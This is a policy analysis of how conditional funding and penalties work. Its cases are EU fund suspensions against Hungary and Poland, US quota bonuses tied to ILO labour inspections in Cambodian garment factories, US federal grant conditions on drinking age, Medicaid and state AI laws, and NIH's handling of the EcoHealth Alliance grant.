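Péter Magyar's Tisza party defeated Orbán on 12 April 2026, after promising to recover the EU money. On 29 May, within weeks of taking office, Magyar agreed with Commission President Ursula von der Leyen on a way to release €16.4 billion. The sum consisted of €10 billion from the recovery fund, the €4.2 billion under the conditionality regulation and €2.2 billion of other cohesion money.

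Hungary still had to pass the laws. *EU unlocks billions in funds for Hungary after reform progress* (Pala, 2026) reports that Hungary agreed to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates crimes against the EU budget, and to phase out the trusts. EU finance ministers approved a revised recovery plan on 10 July, with about €6.5 billion in grants and €3.5 billion in loans. At the end of August, Hungary announced that it had met all the conditions.

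On 23 September the Commission proposed lifting the 2022 measures. The Brussels Times' *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress* lists the changes the Commission cited, including stronger powers for the Integrity Authority, a fuller asset declaration system and more scope for courts to review prosecutors' decisions. The Council agreed on 13 October, which freed the €4.2 billion and reopened Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe to the universities.

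Hungary submitted its only request for recovery money on 30 September. On 20 November the Commission found that it had completed 126 of the 127 milestones and targets and had partly completed the other, an interim report on how well its tax rules worked. The Brussels Times reports that Hungary has two months to respond before the Commission decides whether to reduce the payment. That period ends in January 2027, after the fund's last payment date of 31 December, so Hungary may still lose the money if it replies late.

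Hungary might lose around €40 million over the tax report, or 0.4 per cent of the request, because an average step in the plan is worth about €79 million and the Commission's formula halves the deduction for something like a report. The exact figure depends on how the plan divides its steps between grants and loans. Euronews' *EU Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn recovery fund payment* (2026) quotes sources who expected a "minimal" penalty. If the tax report had been one of the 27 super milestones, it would have held up the entire €10 billion.

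The announcements came well before the money. According to Világgazdaság's *Karnyújtásnyira vannak az uniós milliárdok* (2026), treasury data showed that most of the EU money Hungary received after the election came from programmes that were already running. The newspaper wrote that, as of November, the May agreement had not yet brought in any money.

### What moved Hungary?

Hungary carried out partial reforms while the EU was withholding part of its money, but the 55 per cent suspension was probably not the only cause. The recovery plan's milestones included the same commitments as the 2022 remedies, so by passing an anti-corruption law that autumn, the government could hope both to reduce the suspension and to move closer to receiving the recovery money.

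The judicial reforms of 2023 are better evidence for releasing money in blocks. Meeting the enabling condition on the courts was enough to release €10.2 billion, even if Hungary changed nothing on procurement or asylum. Hungary made the reforms and qualified for the money, though its critics would say it did only as much as it needed to get it.

Orbán's government did not deal with corruption next, even though Hungary needed those reforms to receive about €16 billion, counting both the €6.3 billion and the recovery money left after the advance. That was considerably more than it had received for the judicial reforms. The anti-corruption reforms probably threatened the people in power more. An independent watchdog could have exposed how companies close to the ruling party won their contracts, and few governments would accept that risk for money that goes mostly to railways and schools.

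The full cutoff on recovery money did no better while Orbán was in office, since Hungary never submitted a payment request. After the election, it may have helped. The new government had 27 things to do, a deadline of 31 August and €10 billion to lose, and it acted within four months. However, Hungary and the Commission revised the plan in the summer, when both knew how little time remained, so the 127 steps were presumably ones Hungary could still complete.

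The election explains the timing of the release far better than either design. The suspensions had been in force since 2022, and most of the anti-corruption conditions remained unmet until a new government took over. Magyar said that "just a few weeks were enough" to reach an agreement.

But the withheld money may have contributed to the election result. Magyar campaigned on recovering it, and Euronext's *Hungary finance minister says EU funds deal will boost economy cut debt* describes an economy that had practically stagnated for three years. If the money did contribute, the penalty worked by influencing voters, and it took more than three years. The size of any effect is unclear, because voters had other reasons to want a change after 16 years under Orbán, and his heavy spending before the election may have hidden part of the loss from them.

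### Poland as a comparison

The EU used only full withholding against Poland. The Law and Justice party, which governed from 2015 to 2023, had brought the courts under political influence, and the EU blocked €59.8 billion of Poland's recovery money and €76.5 billion of cohesion and related funds, together about 17 per cent of GDP. It never used the conditionality regulation against Poland.

The Polish government responded much as Hungary's did. It closed the disciplinary chamber that had punished judges, but the Commission did not consider its changes sufficient. Governments therefore made limited reforms under both a full cutoff and a partial one, and those reforms did not release the recovery money in either country.

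In Poland's 2023 election, Donald Tusk's Civic Platform promised to repair relations with the EU and recover the funds, and his coalition won. Csaky finds little evidence that the suspensions caused a backlash against the EU, and thinks the prospect of losing the money helped unite voters behind pro-European candidates. On 29 February 2024 the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive the full €136 billion.

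The Commission released Poland's money before Poland had passed the main reforms. The new justice minister had presented an action plan, but President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the previous government, could veto the laws. *‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim* calls the release a bet on the next presidential election. The Commission lost that bet in June 2025, when Karol Nawrocki won with Law and Justice's support. By then the EU had given up its main means of pressure, although keeping the money blocked would not have enabled Tusk's government to overcome a veto.

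The Commission waited for Hungary to pass the laws before releasing the money. It may have learned from Poland, but Magyar was also in a stronger position after his landslide victory. According to DW, he said Hungary would be able to pass the legislation the agreement required.

The comparison supports the view that a change of government mattered more than the choice between a partial and a full cut. It cannot show what the new governments would have done if the funds had not been frozen. Both leaders wanted better relations with the EU anyway, and no third country had a similar decline and election but kept its money throughout.

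### Accusations of politics from both sides

Critics object that the Commission released the money in exchange for political favours or promises. Their evidence is strongest for December 2023, when the Commission accepted disputed reforms, and February 2024, when it accepted reforms that were mostly unwritten. Members of the European Parliament remained suspicious after Hungary's change of government and wanted more openness about the €16.4 billion, according to Euronews' *Hungary submits revised EU recovery plan as MEPs demand transparency* (2026).

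The opposite complaint is that the EU withheld the money because it disliked the government. Hungary and Poland challenged the conditionality regulation at the Court of Justice, arguing that it bypassed Article 7 of the EU treaty, under which a country can lose its voting rights only after all the others agree that it has seriously breached EU values. The court rejected the challenge in early 2022. Orbán's government also disputed the Commission's findings on corruption and said its own 17 remedies had fully addressed them.

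The speed of the release in 2026 gives this complaint some support. Hungary reported its new measures on 9 September, and the Commission approved them two weeks later, after finding earlier ones inadequate for nearly four years. Magyar rejects the complaint. He said in May that the delays had been about corruption and that his predecessor had lied in blaming them on disagreements over migration and Ukraine.

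The details mostly support Magyar's account. In 2022 the Council objected to weak asset declarations, prosecutors who could ignore judges, and politicians on the boards of university trusts. Hungary changed its rules in all three areas in 2026. The EU also did not release all the money to the friendlier government at once. Portfolio reports that it kept about €2.2 billion blocked over academic freedom, and further sums over asylum and child protection law.

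It is less clear whether the Commission would have trusted Orbán's government to apply the same laws. The Commission had always been concerned with practice as well as legislation, and two weeks is too short to see how a new anti-corruption system works, so it probably gave Magyar some credit for his intentions. That may have been reasonable, but a government cannot earn such credit by completing a list of requirements.

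### Conditions in the next EU budget

Experience with Hungary and Poland has influenced proposals for the 2028 to 2034 budget. In its early plans, the Commission wrote that "not a single euro" should go to activities where the rule of law is not safe. It wanted to tie the budget more closely to its annual reports on the rule of law in each country. Csaky suggests that this could mean automatically suspending funds when a government ignores a report's recommendations.

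An automatic rule would make the penalty more certain and leave less room for bargains like the one people suspected in December 2023. But the reports cover a wide range of subjects, and someone would still have to judge whether a government had followed a recommendation. The Commission would also need a way to set the size of the cut according to how serious the lapse was.

In 2024, Finland and Sweden proposed extending conditions like those on cohesion money to farm subsidies, which make up about a third of the EU budget. This would considerably increase how much a country could lose, but farmers would be among the first to feel the loss, and governments may be no more willing to carry out that threat than donors were to stop paying for teachers.

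Another proposal, supported by the liberal Renew Europe group in the European Parliament, is to redirect withheld money. Under this "smart conditionality", the Commission could bypass a national government and pay civil society groups and other organisations that uphold EU values. Hungary permanently lost at least €1 billion, with no benefit to its towns or universities, and redirection could have kept some of that money in the country. Redirection might also make the EU more willing to withhold funds because, as in Svensson's plan for aid, the money could be spent elsewhere.

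Governments are unlikely to welcome the idea. The budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, said only that the Commission would look into it. A government could also obstruct the groups that received the money, or call them foreign agents.

*‘Unfreezing’ EU Funds at a Whim* argues for a broader right to sue over decisions to release funds, so that civil society groups would not have to rely on the European Parliament to do so. Ćapeta adds in her opinion that unpublished decisions prevent the public from checking why the Commission paid. Broader rights to sue and published decisions would make an undeserved release harder, but a lawsuit can take years, and Hungary had access to the money released in December 2023 long before Ćapeta gave her opinion.

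All these proposals assume that the government needs the money. Hungary and Poland receive more from the EU budget than they pay in, while Germany, France and Austria pay in more than they receive. Csaky asks whether a freeze would matter to a net contributor whose government began to undermine the courts.

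## Cambodia: garment market access tied to labour inspections

A government can withhold access to its market as well as money. In 2020, the EU ended duty-free entry for some Cambodian goods. Two decades earlier, the United States had tried a reward instead, letting Cambodia sell it more clothes if factory conditions improved.

### A quota that grew with working conditions

Until 2005, rich countries set quotas on clothing imports from most developing countries. Cambodia joined the trade late and had no quota, and its clothing exports grew from almost nothing in 1994 to nearly half a billion dollars in 1998. American manufacturers then asked for limits, while American labour groups asked their government to review abuses in the factories. Polaski (2005), in *Combining Global and Local Forces*, describes how the two demands led to a single agreement. She was the State Department's senior official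 for international labour affairs until 2002, so she is not a neutral judge of the results.

Kolben reports in *Trade, monitoring, and the ILO* that many workers in Cambodian garment factories paid middlemen at least a month's wages to get a job, and that factories forced them to work overtime, sometimes without extra pay. The head labour inspector told Kolben that his staff had already resolved the problems at one Nike supplier, but the workers there disputed this. Government inspectors earned less than the workers they were supposed to protect, and many took bribes.

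The *Cambodia Bilateral Textile Agreement* of January 1999 set ceilings on the main types of clothing, which would grow by 6 per cent a year regardless of labour conditions. By 1 December each year, the United States would decide whether conditions in the industry "substantially comply" with Cambodian labour law and international standards. If they did, the ceilings would rise by another 14 per cent for the following year. This bonus would expire after that year unless the United States made a new positive finding. For information on the factories, the two governments turned to the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency that had never inspected workplaces before.

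### The bonus in each year

As written, the agreement offered 14 per cent or nothing. The United States instead paid part of the bonus from the start.

| Quota year | Bonus | Maximum | When the United States announced it | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5%, then 4% | 14% | May and autumn 2000 | Progress on working conditions, then continued efforts |
| 2001 | 9% | 14% | January 2001 | Only a reference to the labour clause |
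| 2002 | 9% | 18% | January 2002 | Three years of progress in reforming factory conditions |
| 2003 | 12% | 18% | December 2002 | Only a reference to the labour clause |
| 2004 | 14%, then 4% | 18% | December 2003 and January 2005 | The labour clause, then continuing efforts |

Two notices in the US government's official journal, one in the Federal Register (2000) and one in a later issue, give the reasons for 2000. The Cambodia Daily's *US Delay on Garment Quota Irks Minister* gives the split between 5 and 4 per cent. The Federal Register (2001) and the Federal Register (2002) give the figures for 2001 and 2003.

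The United States granted the first bonuses before the ILO had started inspections. A US Embassy spokesman told the Phnom Penh Post that the increases were "encouragement", not recognition of substantial compliance. An embassy source added that, without ILO monitors, it was important to recognise the government's progress on labour law and its new advisory committee on labour. The United States was therefore rewarding the government for new rules and institutions, regardless of conditions in the factories.

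A strict reading of the agreement would probably have left Cambodia with no bonus in those years. A partial bonus kept some reward in place but disappointed its recipients. Phnom Penh Post's *US challenged on quota* reports that Commerce Minister Cham Prasidh complained that a promised 14 per cent had become 9, and asked for 28. The head of the manufacturers' association, who had hoped for 30, called 9 per cent "not a worthwhile increase" in The Cambodia Daily's *US Renews Cambodian Textile Pact With Cambodia*. Both men wanted a larger bonus, so they had an interest in playing this one down.

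The two governments extended the agreement to 2004 and raised the maximum bonus to 18 per cent. *U.S.-Cambodian Textile Agreement Links Increasing Trade with Improving Workers' Rights* (2002), from the US trade representative's office, made the graded bonus official policy by stating that the office could increase the 2002 bonus during the year if Cambodia made further substantial progress.

Polaski values the 2002 bonus at $56.4 million, which is 9 per cent of that year's $627 million in exports under quota. That total already included sales made under the bonus, so a better estimate is about $52 million, or nearly $6 million in sales for each percentage point. This estimate assumes the factories used all of the extra quota.

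Late decisions on quota increases weakened the incentive. Cambodia learned of its first increase in May 2000, five months after the decision was due. For 2004, Federal Register's *Announcement of Import Restraint Limits for Certain Cotton, Wool and Man-Made Fiber* (2003) announced a 14 per cent increase in advance, but Federal Register's *Adjustment of Import Limits for Certain Cotton, Wool and Man-Made Fiber Textile* (2005) added the last 4 percentage points only after the quotas had ended. The late addition could help only with goods that had left Cambodia by 31 December 2004, so factories could not respond to it by making more clothes.

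### One bonus for about 200 factories

The United States awarded the bonus to the whole country, so a factory that broke the rules could still profit from other factories' compliance. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 equal factories would each earn $100,000 from the bonus if they all complied, and that compliance costs each of them $40,000. Each factory gains $60,000 if they all comply. But if the bonus shrinks in proportion to the number of factories that break the rules, a single factory that stops complying saves $40,000 and loses only $500 of its own bonus. The other 199 factories also lose $500 each.

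At first, factories could also choose whether to let the ILO inspect them. A factory that refused avoided the cost of improving working conditions and could still share the bonus. In 2001 the Cambodian government reserved export quota to the United States for factories in the monitoring programme, and all the factories joined.

Any factory that refused inspection faced a full cutoff, and this worked. But the regulation only required factories to take part in inspections, not to pass them. In the example, a factory that lets the inspectors in but ignores their advice still saves $40,000 and loses $500.

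The same agreement was much tougher on customs fraud. If a factory refused a visit to check whether its goods came from Cambodia, the government had to suspend the factory's export licences until the visit took place. The United States could also deduct the amount of any fraudulent shipments from the national quota, or up to three times that amount after repeated offences. The negotiators applied neither the factory cutoff nor the rising national penalty to forced overtime or unpaid wages.

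### Naming factories after a second visit

The ILO gave factories another reason to improve by publishing their names. After the first visits, it published results for a group of factories without naming them. The factories then had several months to fix the problems, much like a cure period. Inspectors returned, and the next report named each factory and listed which recommendations it had carried out.

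Foreign brands could use the reports to move their orders elsewhere. In the invented example, a factory would be better off complying if being named would cost it more than $39,500 in profit. Many buyers told their suppliers to hand over the inspection reports as soon as they received them, without waiting for publication.

Nike left Cambodia after a BBC programme interviewed two apparently underage workers at one of its suppliers, and returned after the ILO published its first report. Nike had its own monitoring before the programme, but Polaski argues that the public would not have trusted a company's findings about its own suppliers.

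Polaski's other evidence for the influence of buyers is weaker. Between 1999 and 2002, Cambodia's exports of quota garments to the United States rose by 45 per cent, while its exports of non-quota garments rose by 302 per cent. Polaski concludes that buyers were choosing Cambodia for its labour standards even where there was no quota bonus to gain. But factories could expand freely only in non-quota garments, so those exports might have grown faster anyway. They also started from a low base, rising from 16 to 35 per cent of the total on Polaski's dollar figures. (She gives 19 and 53 per cent, which are the ratios of non-quota to quota exports.) Some in the industry told The Cambodia Daily that buyers did not reward compliance.

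### Results in 121 factories

Polaski tabulated the ILO's findings for 121 factories that inspectors had visited at least twice by mid-2004. Inspectors used a 156-item checklist. By the second visit, about 61 per cent of the factories had carried out between one third and two thirds of the recommendations, 8 per cent had carried out more than two thirds, and about 31 per cent had carried out less than a third. These figures somewhat overstate progress because they include recommendations that factories had only partly carried out.

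| Issue | No problems at first visit | Fixed all problems | Fixed some | Fixed none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 8 | 27 | 79 | 7 |
| Working hours | 21 | 31 | 26 | 43 |
| Health and safety | 0 | 0 | 117 | 4 |
| Freedom to form unions | 2 | 22 | 67 | 30 |

Nearly every factory made some safety improvements, though none fixed everything. But 43 factories changed nothing about working hours, and 30 changed nothing about unions. A factory can clear a fire exit in an afternoon, but shorter hours may mean hiring more people or turning down an urgent order. As with the EU's milestones, the changes that cost the most or threatened the people in charge were often left undone.

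It is hard to say what caused the improvements, because every factory faced the bonus, the inspections and the prospect of being named at about the same time, and there was no comparison group. Some of the change may also have come from new rules the two governments worked out in their twice-yearly talks. One of these rules set up an arbitration council, which heard 28 cases in its first ten months and resolved 85 per cent of the disputes.

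### After the quotas and the names disappeared

The bonus ended with the quota system on 1 January 2005. The government and the manufacturers had asked the ILO in 2003 to stay on, and both contributed money, which suggests that factories had not accepted inspections only to earn the bonus. Carnegie Endowment's *Promoting Cambodia's Competitiveness in Post-MFA World* (2005) lists among the programme's features the government's commitment that every factory would take part.

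They hoped that a reputation for decent conditions would keep buyers in Cambodia once China and other large producers could export freely. In a World Bank survey, buyers rated Cambodia's labour standards above those of its regional competitors and said they would keep buying if credible ILO monitoring continued. Buyers were not bound by these promises, but the decision to keep paying for inspections suggests that the industry took the promises seriously.

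The ILO stopped publishing the names of non-compliant factories in 2006 and resumed in 2014. Buyers could still ask a supplier for its report in the meantime, so factories with well-known customers lost less of their incentive to comply than factories whose customers did not care. Economists who tracked individual factories through the inspection records found that some slipped back after improving. They also argued that better conditions helped factories survive, although good management may explain both.

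A Cambodian agency was originally meant to take over the inspections in 2009. The law article *The ILO's Better Factories Cambodia program* warns that local bodies in many countries cannot take on supervision quickly, and recommends that the ILO manage such programmes for the long term.

### The EU withdraws a fifth of Cambodia's access

As one of the world's poorest countries, Cambodia could export everything except arms to the EU duty-free. In February 2020 the European Commission decided to withdraw part of this access over serious and systematic violations of human and labour rights. Cambodia's Supreme Court had dissolved the main opposition party in 2017. The withdrawal took effect in August 2020 and covered some clothing and footwear, all travel goods, and sugar. The Commission valued the affected exports at about €1 billion a year, a fifth of Cambodia's exports to the EU. It spared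 higher-value clothing and emerging industries to limit the damage to Cambodia's development.

The usual EU duty on clothing is 12 per cent, so €1 billion of exports would incur about €120 million a year. The ruling party evidently thought this worth paying. In 2023 a court sentenced the former opposition leader, Kem Sokha, to 27 years for treason, and the authorities kept the strongest remaining opposition party out of that year's election. Exports to the EU fell in 2020 and later recovered, but the pandemic reduced European clothing sales in the same months, so the effect of the duty is hard to isolate.

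The EU had gone further with Myanmar, withdrawing all of the country's tariff preferences in 1997 over forced labour. It restored them in 2013, after the generals had handed power to a nominally civilian government and the ILO had reported progress on forced labour. The political transition probably explains the outcome better than the 16-year loss of preferences does. As in Hungary, who was in power seems to have mattered more than the size of the cut.

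The American bonus depended on things a factory manager could change, such as pay slips and overtime. The EU wanted Cambodia's rulers to tolerate an opposition that might defeat them, but its tariffs fell on factories and workers, who had no say in that decision.

### Paying the inspectors, and preparing for them

The first three years of ILO monitoring cost about $2.1 million, including money the United States added later. The United States paid roughly four fifths of this, and the Cambodian government and the manufacturers' association paid about a tenth each, so the inspectors did not depend on the factories for most of their income. Foreign buyers paid nothing, though the monitoring protected their reputations. Monitoring cost about $3,500 a year per factory, while private inspection and certification in the region could cost up to $10,000. The ILO saved money by hiring eight local inspectors,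 but paid them enough that they had a good deal to lose by taking a bribe.

Eight people could not visit 200 factories very often. By mid-2004, about three years after the first report, they had visited every factory at least once and most at least twice. The yearly bonus decision therefore relied partly on old information, and a factory that let conditions slip after a visit might not be visited again for many months.

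Factory managers also knew that the inspectors would return to check whether their recommendations had been followed, which gave managers time to prepare. They could put up safety notices for the day or tell workers what to say. When Kolben interviewed workers in their neighbourhood in 1999, a man who appeared to be from management arrived on a motorcycle and broke up the conversation. The ILO's inspectors had some protection against this because they spoke Khmer and could meet workers and unions away from the factory.

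Cambodia could have tied the reward more closely to the inspections by dividing the bonus quota among factories according to their results. A factory that refused to pay overtime would then have lost its own extra orders rather than a two-hundredth share of everyone's. But each inspection would have been worth far more money to the factory, and the inspectors would have needed to visit more often and defend every score.

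## United States federal grants: highways, Medicaid, broadband and research safety

The United States Congress often attaches conditions to grants for the 50 states, because the Constitution leaves many subjects to the states and a grant can influence laws that Congress may have no power to write. Each state is judged on its own laws and can lose only its own money, whereas Cambodia's factories shared one national bonus, so each could leave the others to earn it.

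### Five per cent of a state's highway money

In the early 1980s many states let people buy alcohol at 18 or 19, and teenagers from stricter states drove across the border to drink. In July 1984 Congress voted to withhold part of the federal highway grants from any state without a minimum age of 21. U.S. Code's *National minimum drinking age* (1996) sets the first deduction, in October 1986, at 5 per cent of a state's main highway grants, rising to 10 per cent a year later. According to the U.S. Code, the rate has been 8 per cent since fiscal year 2012.

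At first, a state could recover the withheld money by raising its drinking age in time. Under the same section of the U.S. Code, a state permanently loses any money withheld after 30 September 1988.

Most states complied before the first deduction. South Dakota's new drinking age took effect in April 1988 and Wyoming's, the last, in July, three months before the losses became permanent. All 50 states had complied within four years, although the penalty never exceeded a tenth of the affected grants.

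The certainty of the penalty probably encouraged states to comply. The law ordered the transportation secretary to withhold the money, so no official had to decide whether enforcement was worth a dispute with a governor. States also stood to lose little by raising the drinking age apart from some alcohol tax revenue, and Mothers Against Drunk Driving was campaigning for the change. Several states had begun raising the age before 1984, so the penalty doesn't explain all of the increases. The states that acted late are better evidence of its effect. South Dakota challenged the law in court and complied only after it lost.

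Not every jurisdiction fully complied. Louisiana banned people under 21 from buying alcohol but let bars keep selling it to them until 1995. Puerto Rico kept its drinking age at 18 and accepts the loss of the withheld share of its highway funds.

Congress withheld money even more gradually to get states to tighten their drunk-driving laws. Under a law of 2000, states that had not set the legal limit at 0.08 per cent blood alcohol would lose 2 per cent of certain highway money in fiscal year 2004, and 2 percentage points more each year up to 8 per cent. They could recover the money by complying before the loss reached 8 per cent. Every state had adopted the limit by the summer of 2004, whereas an earlier offer of bonus money had persuaded only a few to do so.

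States may stop complying once the penalty is removed, as many did with motorcycle helmet laws. A 1966 law allowed the federal government to withhold part of a state's highway money if the state did not require motorcyclists to wear helmets, and 47 states did so by 1975. When the transportation department prepared to penalise the other three, including California, Congress abolished the penalty. More than half the states repealed or weakened their helmet laws within a few years. States have kept the drinking age, but the penalty for lowering it has never been lifted.

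### How much pressure the Constitution allows

South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer and argued that Congress had no right to stop it. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against the state.

The Bill of Rights Institute's *South Dakota v. Dole* lists the tests the Court applied. A condition must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to a national interest, and not require the state to do anything unconstitutional. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building roads.

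The court added that an offer could be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion". It found that the threat of losing 5 per cent of certain highway grants was far from coercive in that sense. The sum was less than half of one per cent of South Dakota's budget.

For 25 years nobody knew where that point lay. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 then required states to extend Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to many more adults. The federal government would pay all of the extra cost at first and 90 per cent later. A state that refused could lose all its Medicaid money, including what it already received for children, disabled people and the elderly.

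In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices held that it was unconstitutional to threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funding if they refused to expand the program. Medicaid took up more than 20 per cent of the average state's budget, and the federal government paid 50 to 83 per cent of the cost, so a state stood to lose over 10 per cent of its budget. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) recounts that Chief Justice John Roberts called this a "gun to the head" and declined to say how far below 10 per cent a threatened loss would have to be to be constitutional.

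The Medicaid statute allowed the health secretary to withhold part or all of a state's money. Roberts judged the threat by the most she could withhold, and found it unconstitutional. He also treated the expansion as a new programme, which states could not have foreseen when they joined the old one. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg disagreed, because Congress had enlarged Medicaid many times before.

The court let the federal government keep offering states new money to expand Medicaid, but barred it from withholding existing Medicaid funds from states that refused. By 2025, 40 states had accepted and ten still refused. States took longer to accept the offer than they had taken to raise the drinking age under threat of a penalty, but expanding Medicaid was also a far bigger commitment.

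Under the two rulings, Congress may still withhold all of a small grant, or all the money for a new programme that a state declines to join. It may not force a state into something new by threatening to withhold very large sums that the state already depends on. The EU's proportionality rule, which the Council applied to Hungary, instead compares a cut with the risk to the EU's budget. The American limit protects only states, so a university or a company can't invoke it when a funder threatens to stop all funding.

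### Broadband money and state AI laws

The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021, has $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. To discourage states from regulating AI, Republicans in Washington have tried since 2025 to limit this money to states without AI rules, including safety rules.

The first attempt came in June 2025, when Senate Republicans proposed requiring states to stop enforcing most AI laws for ten years if they wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

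President Trump then tried an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), dated 11 December. He argued that 50 different sets of rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would become ineligible for BEAD's non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". States had hoped to spend these funds, which are left over after they have paid for their networks, on things like training and telehealth.

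The order threatens only the programme's non-construction money, which is about half of the total. A state with even one onerous law would lose its whole share of that money. Trump also asked agencies to consider a similar condition for other discretionary grants. Under that condition, a state with an offending law could keep its grant by agreeing not to enforce the law while it receives the money.

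The threat affected state legislation before anyone knew what it covered. Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI BIll Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) describes a Missouri bill that would have made a person or company liable for any harm an AI model caused. Colleagues of the bill's Republican sponsor hesitated because the state might lose $900 million of its $1.7 billion in federal broadband funding. In Louisiana, representatives dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office told them that the White House opposed them, and that opposition may have mattered as much as the money.

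The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which runs BEAD, had said it was looking at only a "handful" of laws. If it had published a list, most states would have known they were safe. Without one, a legislator in Missouri had to allow for the possibility that the state's laws were among them. The Haifa parents faced similar uncertainty before the fine, when they didn't know what the penalty for lateness would be.

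Other states went ahead with AI laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad one in 2026 over the industry's objections, and by June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, but the broadband money was at most one of several pressures. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the old law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

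NTIA was supposed to issue its rules by 11 March 2026. It postponed them, and in June its head, Arielle Roth, promised them for the summer, as Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported. The notice that appeared on 3 September dealt only with construction, letting states use some of the remaining $21 billion for homes and businesses that the first round had missed. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) notes that later guidance still had to specify which states would be excluded because of their AI laws. Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reports that senators from both parties were still asking for that guidance at the end of September.

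The new construction round may reduce the amount of money at risk. StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited update on use of leftover BEAD funds* cites an early estimate that the round could absorb $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. If the AI condition does not apply to that money, $11.7 billion to $15.4 billion would remain at stake. The delay also penalises states with no AI laws. New Hampshire is waiting for nearly $200 million, more than ten times what it received for construction.

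| Condition | What a state could lose | Rough share of one year's state budget | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking age of 21 | 5 per cent of certain highway grants, later 10 | Under 0.5 per cent (South Dakota) | Upheld in 1987 |
| Medicaid expansion | All Medicaid money | Over 10 per cent (average state) | Struck down in 2012 |
| No "onerous" AI law | All non-deployment broadband money | About 2 per cent (Missouri, paid once) | No list of excluded states by the end of September 2026 |

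On size alone, the broadband condition looks closer to the highway case than to Medicaid. It is more likely to be open to challenge over its origin, because Congress didn't mention AI in the 2021 law and the court in *Dole* required conditions to be clear. House Democrats called the restriction "blatantly unlawful" in a March letter that Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026) quotes. The order is qualified by what federal law allows, which leaves NTIA room to retreat.

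States may also take the money and contest the terms. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that California did so in November over different conditions. The state still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from favouring some traffic.

Congress is unlikely to act soon to preserve the funding condition. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sponsor of a House bill is rewriting it to override only state AI laws weaker than the federal standard.

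### The remedies in the grant rules

Research grants usually go to universities or charities, and their conditions often concern safety. The general federal grant rules, in Title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations, let an agency choose how to respond when a recipient breaks a condition.

| Remedy | What the agency does |
|---|---|
| Extra conditions | Pays only after the work is done, asks for more reports, or requires approval before the next phase |
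| Withheld payments | Holds money back until the recipient corrects the lapse |
| Disallowed costs | Refuses to pay for the part of the work that broke the rules |
| Suspension or termination | Stops one grant, in part or in full |
| No further awards | Refuses new or continued money for the project |
| Debarment | Bars the recipient from new grants and contracts across the federal government |

An agency that imposes extra conditions must explain what the recipient has to do to have them lifted, and must lift them promptly once the recipient has done it. The agency turns to the heavier remedies when it decides that extra conditions can't fix the lapse, but it doesn't have to try every step in turn. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years, but officials can extend it. Its stated purpose is to protect the government from unreliable partners, not to punish them.

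Agencies can also end a grant that no longer fits their priorities, even if the recipient has done everything it promised. In August 2025 Trump ordered them to make such terminations easier. Recipients gain less by complying as these terminations become more common.

### EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity, studied viruses that pass from animals to people. In 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded it a grant to study bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth gave about $600,000 of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. After the COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, the grant became part of the argument over where the virus came from.

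On 24 April 2020, a week after Trump said he would end the grant, NIH terminated it. The agency cited its priorities and named no breach, so EcoHealth had nothing to correct. In July NIH withdrew the termination but suspended the grant until EcoHealth met a list of conditions. These included obtaining a virus sample from the Wuhan institute, explaining the reported disappearance of a scientist there, and arranging for outsiders to inspect the laboratory. EcoHealth replied that it had no power to do these things, and the grant stayed suspended for almost three years. The suspension is therefore weak evidence of whether EcoHealth would have met conditions within its control.

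EcoHealth missed the September 2019 deadline for its report on the grant's fifth year. NIH waited nearly two years to ask for the report, and EcoHealth submitted it shortly afterward, in August 2021, so a reminder was evidently enough to get it.

The report's contents caused more trouble than its late filing. In one experiment, mice infected with an altered bat virus became sicker than mice infected with the original. NIH said EcoHealth should have reported the virus's unexpected growth at once, so that the agency could consider new safety measures. EcoHealth answered that it had described the results in its April 2018 report and that nobody at NIH had objected. It also said NIH's online system had locked it out when it tried to file the late report, but NIH later found no evidence of a lockout.

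NIH also asked for the Wuhan institute's laboratory notebooks. EcoHealth passed on the request, but NIH never received them, and in August 2022 it ended the institute's part of the grant. The cut protected American money but removed the institute's last financial reason to hand over the notebooks.

In January 2023 the health department's inspector general published an audit criticising both EcoHealth and NIH. The auditors found that EcoHealth had not monitored its partners well enough, had reported late and had claimed $89,171 in costs that the rules did not allow, about 1 per cent of the $8 million they reviewed. They also found that NIH had failed to follow up on missing reports and had terminated the grant improperly in 2020, without giving a valid reason or the required information on how to appeal.

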